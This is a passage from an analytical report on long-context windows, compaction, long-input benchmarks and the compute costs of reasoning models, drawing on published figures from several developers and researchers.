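Yet the cost of long inputs has been falling, and windows have not grown in response. When Anthropic introduced its million-token window in 2025, it charged twice the normal input price for requests above 200,000 tokens. In March 2026 it dropped the surcharge, so that a 900,000-token request to Claude Opus 4.6 cost the same per token as a 9,000-token one. Anthropic may have accepted lower profits on long requests, so the price cut doesn't prove that its costs fell, but DeepSeek has also reduced the memory and computation that long inputs need. If cost were the only obstacle, at least one large developer would probably have moved to 2 or 4 million tokens by late 2026.

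Customers may have little use for longer windows. Alex Whedon, the chief executive of Subquadratic, a start-up that sells models with very long windows, said in an interview that the businesses his company works with typically limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens even when their model accepts a million (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*). This is one executive's impression of his own customers, though it runs against his company's interest in selling longer windows. Those customers could also have a use for more tokens but be avoiding the cost, or the loss of accuracy that models suffer on long inputs.

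Many companies can also use retrieval-augmented generation as a substitute for a long context window. A separate program searches a document collection and places only the most relevant passages in the window. Whedon objects that the program has to choose passages for anticipated questions. When a user asks something else, the needed material is missing and the search has to start again.

One possible use of longer windows is to let a model learn a job by watching a computer screen. Epoch AI calculated that two screenshots a second, at about 250 tokens each, would use 500 tokens a second. At that rate, a window of one million tokens would hold 33 minutes of recording, ten million would hold under six hours, and ten billion about eight months. Text takes far fewer tokens. Epoch AI estimates that everything an office worker reads and thinks in a day comes to around 100,000 tokens, or some 35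 million a year. A window of that size might let a model gain experience over months without any change to its parameters.

### Compaction

Agents already use compaction to work on tasks whose full record is longer than any of these windows. When the text in the window approaches the limit, the model writes a summary of the older part. The summary might include the goal, the decisions so far and the remaining work. The harness then replaces the old text with the summary, which frees space for the agent to continue. If an agent compacts its history at 900,000 tokens and each summary takes 20,000, every round has room for 880,000 new tokens. After ten rounds, the agent has worked through almost nine million tokens with a one-million-token window.

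Compaction also takes less compute and memory than a longer window. Attention over a continuous text of T tokens involves about T²/2 comparisons. Splitting the text into pieces of length W takes T/W rounds of W²/2 comparisons each, or TW/2 in total, if the summaries are short enough to ignore. For ten million tokens in pieces of one million, this reduces both the number of comparisons and the size of the KV cache to a tenth.

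A summary keeps only what seemed important when the model wrote it, so it may leave out an error message from hour one that turns out to matter in hour six. Epoch AI discusses a related objection, that the know-how a person gains on the job is hard to put into a text summary. Epoch AI thinks models could get better at this, for example by spending idle time reorganising what they have stored.

The results so far suggest that long tasks can go well despite the loss. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, states that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes, though this is a developer's claim about its own product. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, offers a more informative comparison. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's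 default harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with a harness that used compaction, at a cost of $19,000. The model and its context window were the same in both runs, so the 37-point gain came from how the harness managed the history. Compaction explains only part of that gain, because the second harness also preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests.

Compaction probably explains more of the plateau than weak demand does. Developers wanted agents that could work for hours, which might have pushed them towards much longer windows, but compaction was a cheaper way to support such long tasks. It explains less about single questions over huge document collections, where there is no earlier work to summarise.

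### Windows of 4 to 12 million tokens

The company Subquadratic launched in May 2026 with $29 million in funding and a model called SubQ, for which it advertised a window of 12 million tokens. That is only 1.2 times the window of Llama 4 Scout, released thirteen months earlier. The company is named for its sparse attention, in which the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of that length.

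Subquadratic's *SubQ 1.1 Small Technical Report* reports 64.5 times less computation than ordinary attention at a million tokens. That figure covers only the attention operation. In a network of GPT-3's width, ordinary attention takes about seven times as much computation as everything else at that length, so removing almost all of it would reduce the total about sevenfold. The total reduction would be much larger at 12 million tokens, where attention makes up a larger share of the computation.

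The evidence for the 12-million-token window is limited. According to the *SubQ 1.1 Small Model Card*, Subquadratic trained that model on texts of up to 2 million tokens, and its tests at up to 12 million were exploratory. The company's launch post, *Introducing SubQ*, attributes the 12-million-token window to its research model. On MRCR v2, a test of finding several pieces of information spread over a long input, the company reports 83 for a research version and 65.9 for the production model. Only the production model's score had outside verification. That score is well above the 32.2 that Subquadratic lists for Claude Opus 4.7 but below the 74 for GPT-5.5, which has a typical context limit for a commercial model. The research version's score would have put SubQ ahead of both.

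Savant, which Subquadratic released for general use in December 2026, has a window of 4 million tokens. Whedon told Dotson that he wanted customers to get used to a window of that size before the company extended it. Subquadratic also advertises the window as an alternative to compaction that lets agents keep their full history and go back to the original text. At the listed price of $0.10 per million input tokens, filling the window costs $0.40, compared with $18.44 to fill the much smaller input limit of GPT-6 Astra. If customers keep sending 100,000 to 200,000 tokens at that price, cost was not what stopped them from sending more.

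## How much of the context window models can use

A model with a million-token context window accepts a million tokens, but it may not be able to answer questions about everything in them. Since 2023, researchers have tested this ability by giving models long inputs that contain a known answer. A model's usable context length is the input length up to which it still reaches a set accuracy on a given test. The same model may have a usable context length of hundreds of thousands of tokens on one test and only a few thousand on another.

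### The position of the answer

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) changed only the order of the documents given with each question. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. They mixed that paragraph with 9, 19 or 29 others, which a search program had picked as the most relevant without the answer. Then they moved the answer paragraph from the start of the input towards the end.

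Given 20 paragraphs, or about 3,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the answer was in the first paragraph, 53.8% when it was in the tenth and 63.2% when it was in the last. With no paragraphs, it scored 56.1% using only what it had learned in training, slightly better than when the answer was in the tenth paragraph. Given only the paragraph containing the answer, it scored 88.3%. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 was much less sensitive to position, but it scored only between 55.9% and 60.1%.

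Lengthening GPT-3.5 Turbo's context window did not improve its use of text that already fit in the shorter one. Liu and colleagues also tested a version with a window four times as long, and on the 20-paragraph inputs its accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the standard version's at every position.

A model that gets the question last processes all the documents without it, because attention compares each token only with earlier ones. Liu and colleagues put the question both before and after the material. In a lookup test with 300 pairs of random codes, this raised the longer-window GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy at its worst position from 45.6% to 100%. It hardly helped on the Wikipedia questions, so question placement can't be the main reason for the weakness on that task.

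Language models don't always show the dip in the middle either. *HELMET* (2024) repeated the experiment with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the answer was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with an answer in the middle than with one at the start.

### Why a planted sentence is easy to find

The best-known long-input test is the needle in a haystack, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks the model for the information in that sentence. Kamradt hid a sentence about San Francisco among essays by the programmer Paul Graham. Developers soon began citing the test when they announced long context windows. It saturated as most models came close to a perfect score.

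Attention is well suited to this task. Suppose that one attention operation compares the question with n earlier tokens, and that the needle's match score is higher than all the others by a margin Δ. The needle's share of the attention is then

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

To keep the share at one half for an input of n tokens, the margin has to be about ln n. It therefore only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, when the input grows from a thousand tokens to a million. A rare word that occurs only in the question and the needle can provide a large margin.

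Suppose the text contains eight nearly identical passages and the question is about the third. All eight match the question about equally well, so each gets at most about an eighth of the attention, however short the input is. The model also has to work out their order. A real network can do this by combining many attention operations across many layers, so the formula shows where the difficulty comes from but does not set a limit on performance.

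Stories are hard for a different reason, which is that no single sentence may contain the answer. To say whether a character knows a secret in chapter 20, a reader may need to combine a conversation in chapter 3 with a letter in chapter 11. Later events may also have made the sentence that best matches the question out of date. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) criticises needle tests because the evidence can be no broader than the needle, and because a needle unrelated to the surrounding text is easier to retrieve. Its own test uses pairs of nearly identical claims about novels, written by people who had read the books.

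### Advertised and effective length in RULER

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) made the needle test harder. Its 13 tasks include finding one planted number among similar ones, listing the most frequent words in a text, and answering questions with distracting documents in the input. In another task, statements such as "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" are scattered through the text, and the model has to list every variable that equals 12345.

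The team ran 17 models at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples per task at each length. They set the pass mark at 85.6%, the score of the small model Llama 2 7B on inputs of 4,000 tokens. A model's effective length was the longest tested length at which its average score was above that mark. All 17 had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed at that length.

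| Model | Advertised window | Effective length | Score at 4K | Score at 32K | Score at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | over 128K | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 96.6 | 93.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 96.5 | 94.8 | 66.6 |
| GLM4 9B | 1M | 64K | 94.7 | 89.9 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 32K | 96.9 | 94.1 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, extended by GradientAI | 1M | 16K | 95.1 | 85.4 | 72.1 |
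| LWM 7B | 1M | under 4K | 82.3 | 69.1 | 65.0 |

Four of these seven models advertised a window of a million tokens, but their effective lengths ranged from under 4,000 to over 128,000. The advertised figure is therefore almost useless for judging which of them can handle a long document.

Because the pass mark is fixed, a model's effective length depends on both its accuracy on short inputs and how much accuracy it loses as the input grows. LWM lost only 17 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, while Qwen2 lost 43, but LWM never reached the pass mark, even on the shortest inputs. A small difference in score can also change the effective length a lot. The extended Llama 3 missed the pass mark by 0.2 points at 32,000 tokens, which halved its effective length.

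The models often made cruder errors than failing to find the right passage. Yi-34B, a model with a 200,000-token window, had to list the common words in a text after seeing one worked example. At 128,000 tokens, over 80% of its output was copied from the example. When Hsieh and colleagues filled the whole input with decoy needles, its accuracy at 256,000 tokens fell by about 40 points. They present RULER as a convenient check and warn that they could not verify how well its artificial tasks represent real ones.

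Asking for several needles at once also lowers scores, but in *Needle Threading* (2024) the length of the input mattered far more, and the number of needles had little effect on the stronger models. Models had to look up as many as 25 codes in one input. Several fell below 20% accuracy as they neared their window limits, while GPT-4o stayed almost perfect.

### Questions that share no words with the answer

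NoLiMa, a benchmark that Modarressi and colleagues published in 2025, removes the words shared by the question and the needle, which make needles easy to find. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to connect the opera house with the city. According to *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), each needle consists of a character's name and one fact, and supports both one-step and two-step questions. A two-step question might be which character has been to Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden.

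Scores for two small models show how much this matters. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares their results on NoLiMa with those on a more ordinary question-answering task:

| Model | Test | 4K tokens | 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | question answering | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% |
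| Qwen3-4B | question answering | 85.2% | 75.4% |

On the ordinary task, both models kept almost nine tenths of their accuracy at 32,000 tokens. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B kept less than half and Qwen3-4B about an eighth. Both were weak on NoLiMa even at 4,000 tokens, perhaps because models this small haven't learned where many buildings are. But missing knowledge can't explain the drop with length, since the task requires the same facts at 4,000 tokens as at 32,000. The paper's own method, which adjusts the position encoding to suit the question and adds no geographic knowledge, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%.

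Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried to separate these influences. "Context rot" is a common name for the loss of accuracy as inputs grow. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if customers believe that long inputs work badly, but it published its code so others can check the results.

Chroma's researchers objected that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question–needle pairs need outside knowledge, so the test measures knowledge along with retrieval. They wrote eight needles for each question, some worded much like the question and others quite differently. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. On short inputs, the better models could match even the distant needles to the question. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster on those needles than on the closer ones. The needle's position made no notable difference,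 unlike in the 2023 experiments.

In another experiment, the question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the answer in the needle was to write every week. The researchers then added decoys, such as advice from a college professor to write every day. One decoy was enough to lower accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Accuracy counts both as failures, although a user would probably prefer no answer to a wrong one.

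Chroma found that all 18 models were better at finding a needle when the surrounding sentences were shuffled. This undermines the idea that a needle is easy to find because it interrupts an argument, which would make it harder to find among sentences in random order. Chroma offers no firm explanation for the result.

In its most practical experiment, Chroma asked models 306 questions about long chat histories, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, it wrongly replied that the history didn't give the dates. The comparison somewhat favors retrieval, because Chroma made the short versions using labels that mark the relevant passages. A search program has no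 such labels and will sometimes miss a relevant passage.

### The input length at which a model scores 80%

Epoch AI used results like these from two tests to estimate a trend that can be compared with the growth of the context window. MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) gives the model a long conversation in which the user has made several very similar requests. The model must retrieve the reply to one of them, such as the second. Epoch AI used the two-needle setting, where the target has one near-duplicate. Fiction.liveBench tests comprehension of stories, with inputs of up to 192,000 tokens.

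For each model and each test, the researchers fitted a straight line to accuracy A, in percent, against the logarithm of the input length L, and then solved for the length at which the line crosses 80%:

A = a + b log₁₀ L, which gives L₈₀ = 10^((80 − a)/b)

If a model scores 95% at 1,000 tokens and 85% at 10,000, it loses ten points for every tenfold increase in length, and the line through those scores reaches 80% at about 31,600 tokens. If it had scored 86% at 10,000 tokens, the estimate would be about 46,400. A difference of one percentage point raises the estimate by almost half because the line is shallow and the length axis is logarithmic.

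The researchers then averaged the lengths from the two tests. Some results look very different from the advertised windows:

| Model | Release | Context window | 80% length (tokens) | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2M | 6,855 | 0.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200K | 19,614 | 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10M | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1M | 2,434 | 0.2% |
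| o3 | April 2025 | 200K | 125,941 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1M | 876,930 | 88% |

Llama 4 Scout had the longest window in the data but an 80% length of about 350 words. This is mostly because the model has trouble with these tasks at any length, as with LWM in RULER, and not because it loses track of the text after one page. OpenAI's o3 had a window a fiftieth as long and an 80% length 271 times as long.

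The reasoning models o1 and o3 did far better than GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model from the same developer. Epoch AI's data also list some models twice, with one entry marked "8k", apparently for a reasoning allowance of 8,000 tokens. With this allowance, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rises from 18,442 to 141,892 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 2,611 to 13,533. Much of the measured improvement in context use may therefore come from more computation per answer.

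### How far to trust the growth rate

A line fitted to the best 80% lengths gives growth of 3,000 times a year, or a doubling about every month, with a 90% interval of 200 to 20,000 times a year. The bottom of that range is well above the 30 times a year that Epoch AI estimates for the context window. Epoch AI concludes that the ability to use long inputs was probably growing faster than the inputs, but cautions that the rate is hard to estimate precisely.

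The data cover less than nine months, from September 2024 to June 2025, and the result depends on very few models. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3, the 80% length grew about 180-fold per year. Extending the comparison by seven weeks, to the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, raises the rate to about 1,100-fold. The top-ten rule for including models adds to the problem, as it did for window sizes. Qwen Turbo qualified in November 2024 with an 80% length of only 57 tokens because there were so few earlier entries.

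The longest values are also the least certain. Stories in Fiction.liveBench stop at 192,000 tokens, and a few models still score above 80% at that length. Their 80% lengths on this test are estimated by extending the line past the data, and nobody has checked whether accuracy keeps falling at the same pace there.

Models' results on the two tests are also only weakly correlated. The logarithm of the 80% length on one test accounts for only 37% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.37). Of the 56 models with any results, 26 had taken only one test. Epoch AI considers the correlation reasonable and used it to predict the missing lengths. Because the correlation is so weak, a prediction for a single model can easily be several times too high or too low.

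Two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how unstable the measure can be. Both are labelled 03-25, but the experimental release has an 80% length of 122,505 tokens and the preview has one of 13,643, a ninefold gap between what look like two versions of the same model. If the label refers to one model, differences in testing or gaps in the data can produce a change as large as several months of the supposed trend. The May version reached 25,747 tokens, and the June version reached 34 times that.

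This pace could not have lasted, because another year of 3,000-fold growth would have brought the 80% length to 2.6 billion tokens by June 2026, when the leading commercial windows held about a million. The data do support the narrower claim that by mid-2025, the best models could do these two tasks at lengths where models from autumn 2024 had mostly failed.

That result is narrow and doesn't hold up well when the task changes slightly. When the conversation contained seven near-duplicates instead of one, even the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only on inputs of 8,000 tokens.

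### One million tokens in 2026

Developers have since moved to a revised test, MRCR v2, and report results at the full length of a million-token window. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% in the eight-needle setting, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the previous autumn. Sonnet is a cheaper line than Opus, so some of the gain may have come from the change of line rather than from five months of progress. Still, the best model of mid-2025 had failed with eight needles at a small fraction of this length.

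Progress after that was not steady. Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, scored only 32.2% in Subquadratic's comparison, against 74.0% for GPT-5.5. It is unclear from the scores alone whether the newer model had become much worse at telling similar passages apart or was tested under less favourable settings. Either explanation makes it hard to draw a trend line through each company's newest model, because Anthropic's would rise from 18.5% to 76% and then fall to 32.2%.

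None of these four models reaches 80% at a million tokens. By the standard Epoch AI used in 2025, each model's usable length on this test would be shorter than its advertised window, though perhaps not by much for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

### Long inputs that an agent collects itself

In all these tests, the model gets one long text. Agents instead gather their input as they work and have to decide what to read. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measures how well they perform as the amount of material grows. In one task, the agent has to collect the dates of final exams from a course website and from emails, and enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the researchers add courses, announcements and messages. The size of the environment is the number of tokens in everything the agent would need to read, and it ranges from 8,000 to 256,000. Each size has 15 tasks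 in five versions, and a program checks whether the final files are correct.

| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.05M | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
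| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash had by far the largest window but solved only about a fifth of the tasks at 128,000 tokens. Which model looks best depends on the threshold. With a pass mark of 80%, Claude Opus 4.5 has a usable length of at least 32,000 tokens, while GPT-5.2 scores below the mark even at 8,000. If usable length is instead defined as the longest input at which a model keeps at least half of its score at 8,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's is over 128,000 tokens and Opus 4.5's is under 96,000.

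Many failures came from stopping too early. In a shop with more than 200 products, one agent fetched the first 100, found none that met the criteria and stopped without checking the rest. For most models, the number of tool calls levelled off once the environment passed about 96,000 tokens, even though there was more to read. Some agents also corrupted information they had already found. One read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

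Some of the decline has causes other than poor use of context. A shop with more products takes more steps to search, so the work increases with the length of the text even if the instructions stay the same. At 128,000 tokens, Opus 4.5 also used an average of 433,000 tokens per task, more than twice what its window holds, so the software cut off the oldest part.

Better handling of the input recovered some of the loss. Zeng and colleagues let models write short programs that call the tools and return only the final result, which keeps long intermediate outputs out of the window. At 128,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%. Compaction helped much less. It added 2.7 points for Gemini 3 Flash and subtracted 2.7 for GPT-5.2, a difference of two tasks out of 75 each. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic's own version of the program-writing tool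 raised the score from 34.0% to 49.3%, while Anthropic's ready-made agent software lowered it to 26.7%.

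## Reasoning models and the cost of a score

Reasoning models score much higher than other models on mathematics and science exams, but they also write far more text before they answer. Generating that text takes computation, so a higher score may come from a better model, more computation or both. Measuring the trend in scores since 2024 requires separating these two effects.

### How developers train a reasoning model

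OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 but described its training only in outline. DeepSeek published a detailed account of its own model four months later. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. They gave it mathematics, programming and logic problems with answers that a program can check. For mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, and for programming, it runs the model's code on test cases.

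The model writes 16 solutions to each problem. A solution earns a reward r for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required layout. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of solution i, and std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in solutions with a negative one. Suppose all 16 solutions have the right layout, and 4 of them are correct and earn one extra point. The correct solutions then have an advantage of 1.73, and the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that already solves some hard problems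 occasionally.

The solutions grew steadily longer during training, although the reward did not depend on their length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, as the model more often went back over a step or tried another approach. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of that gain was a jump after step 8,200 of 10,400, when Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum solution length to 65,536 tokens.

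This experimental model, R1-Zero, occasionally mixed English and Chinese in one solution. DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the released model, R1. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, only slightly above R1-Zero's score.

DeepSeek also made an ordinary chat model, V3, from the same base. A comparison of the two gives a good idea of what reasoning training adds:

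| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), percentile among human competitors | 58.7 | 96.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| MMLU | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The largest gains came in mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check an answer quickly. Testing a software repair takes much longer, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on that kind of task. Writing has no correct answer to check against. When the team used another model to judge helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. A trend based on mathematics exams will therefore overstate how much reasoning training has improved models at other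 work.

R1 solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, compared with 22% for V3 and 13% for GPT-4o. The exam took place after R1's training, so contamination doesn't explain its lead in mathematics.

The additional training was also cheap. Guo and colleagues estimated that it cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour and excluding the cost of the base model. Much of the expense of a reasoning model comes later, each time it writes thousands of tokens to answer a question.

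### Single answers and majority votes

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1-preview, gave results for that model, for GPT-4o and for o1, a stronger version that was not yet available. It scored each model by the average accuracy of a single answer and by a majority vote, in which the model answers the same question 64 times and the most common answer counts.

| Test | Scoring | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
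|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | single answer | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024 | majority of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | single answer | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | majority of 64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |

On AIME, o1 scored 74.4% and GPT-4o scored 9.3% when each gave a single answer, a lead of 65 points for o1. Comparing o1's majority votes with GPT-4o's single answers would raise the lead to 74 points, and comparing o1's single answers with GPT-4o's majority votes would lower it to 61. OpenAI also ran o1 at its maximum test-time compute, whereas the model that customers could use that day scored 44.6%.

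A majority vote helps only if the correct answer is the most common one. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered over many numbers, a vote over 64 answers will nearly always be right. If the model is right 10% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, a larger vote makes the wrong result more likely. GPT-4o gained only four points from voting on AIME, so its most common answer was probably wrong on most problems. OpenAI raised o1's accuracy to 93% by generating 1,000 answers per problem and ranking them with a trained scoring function.

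GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options per question. After the correction for guessing, GPT-4o's 50.6% becomes 34% and o1's 77.3% becomes 70%, so the share of questions answered without guessing roughly doubled. Uncorrected accuracy rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. A plausible reason is that physics questions more often need a chain of calculations, while a biology question may require a fact that the model either learned in training or didn't.

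### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The scores of OpenAI's GPT models rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, although simple programs that tried out many possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the benchmark, tested a preview of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, on 100 puzzles that are not public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results at two levels of compute:

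| Compute | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 335,000 | 75.7% | $26 |
| High | 1,024 | 57 million | 87.5% | $4,560 |

People solved the same kind of puzzle for about $5 each. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord calculated that o3, at the high setting, wrote roughly as much text per puzzle as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*).

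An attempt took about 56,000 tokens at either compute setting, so OpenAI used the additional compute to make 171 times as many attempts rather than to lengthen the chain of thought. The extra attempts raised the odds of a correct answer from 3.1 to 7, a factor of 2.2, whereas going from GPT-4o to o3 at low compute had multiplied the odds by 59. ARC Prize concluded that more compute would not have brought GPT-4 anywhere near o3's results, which is consistent with GPT-4o's small gain from voting on AIME. However, OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize could not test a version without that training.

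The cost figures have changed several times since the test. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, gave $6,677 as the cost of the low-compute run on a separate set of 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize now lists $66,772 for that run. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported that the estimate for the high-compute run had risen from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle. The current figure is $4,560.

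The token counts show that these revisions came from changes in the assumed price per token. The preview never had its own price, so ARC Prize used the prices of other OpenAI models. Its first estimates work out at about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, which was about ten times as high, and in December 2025 to that of o3-pro, $80 per million. The entry for the public puzzles still seems to use the o1-pro price, since the run would cost about $8,900 at $80 per million. A cost per task is therefore only as reliable as the price used to calculate it. Token counts are a more stable measure, although a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

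The o3 that customers received in April 2025 was a different model with less test-time compute. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, o3 returned answers for 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were correct. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 didn't answer were probably harder. Counting the unanswered puzzles as failures would have given a score of about 30%.

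### Scores as a function of compute

A reasoning model has a curve of scores against test-time compute instead of one score. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included such a curve for AIME, with accuracy rising fairly smoothly against the logarithm of compute. One formula with this shape is

p / (1 − p) = k · C^κ

where p is the score as a fraction, C is the compute per question, k sets the starting level and κ sets the steepness. Each doubling of compute multiplies the odds by 2^κ. The curve flattens near 100%, as the curves for exam scores do.

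A comparison of two models therefore needs to state how many tokens each one used. Guo and colleagues tested R1 and GPT-4o on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens per problem. R1 solved 61.8% but used an average of 8,793 tokens, about twelve times as many.

With a budget of about 11,400 tokens, GPT-4o could answer each problem 16 times and choose the most common answer. Guo and colleagues found that this hardly improved its score, so R1 kept nearly all of its lead even though GPT-4o used more tokens than R1. With a budget of 711 tokens, R1 would have to stop after about a twelfth of its usual length. Guo and colleagues did not test R1 at this budget, but it would probably lose most of its lead and might fall behind GPT-4o.

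The budget affects trends in the same way. The odds of a correct answer on ARC-AGI-1 grew 13-fold from GPT-4o to the released o3 at low effort, but 133-fold from GPT-4o to the o3 preview at high compute. A chart could show either increase as the progress from GPT-4o to o3. The preview came before the released model and scored higher, so a line through the two points labelled "o3" would slope downward.

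ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* found no single best system among those it tested. It recommended o3 for the highest accuracy and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for a balance of accuracy and cost. Models like these form a Pareto frontier, meaning no other model is both cheaper and more accurate than any of them.

More tokens don't help on every problem. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) sampled 128 answers to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems from a model that could write up to 128,000 tokens. With very long chains of thought, the model reliably solved a few problems that it rarely solved with short ones, but it still didn't reliably solve others. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes R1 starting with a wrong approach to an AIME problem and never recovering, despite a long chain of thought. On a multiplication problem, R1 found the right product but then failed to verify it.

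ARC Prize likewise found that o3's slower answers were more often wrong. But models write more on harder problems. R1, for example, used under 7,000 tokens on easy competition problems and over 18,000 on the hardest. The ARC Prize finding therefore doesn't show that extra thinking made the answers worse. To measure the effect of the thinking budget, testers have to give the same model the same problems at different budgets.

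### Falling prices and rising bills

Gundlach and his co-workers at MIT studied how the cost of a score changes over time. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. They fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

The price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, t is the date, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a constant score. The main estimates cover models on the Pareto frontier when they appeared:

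| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
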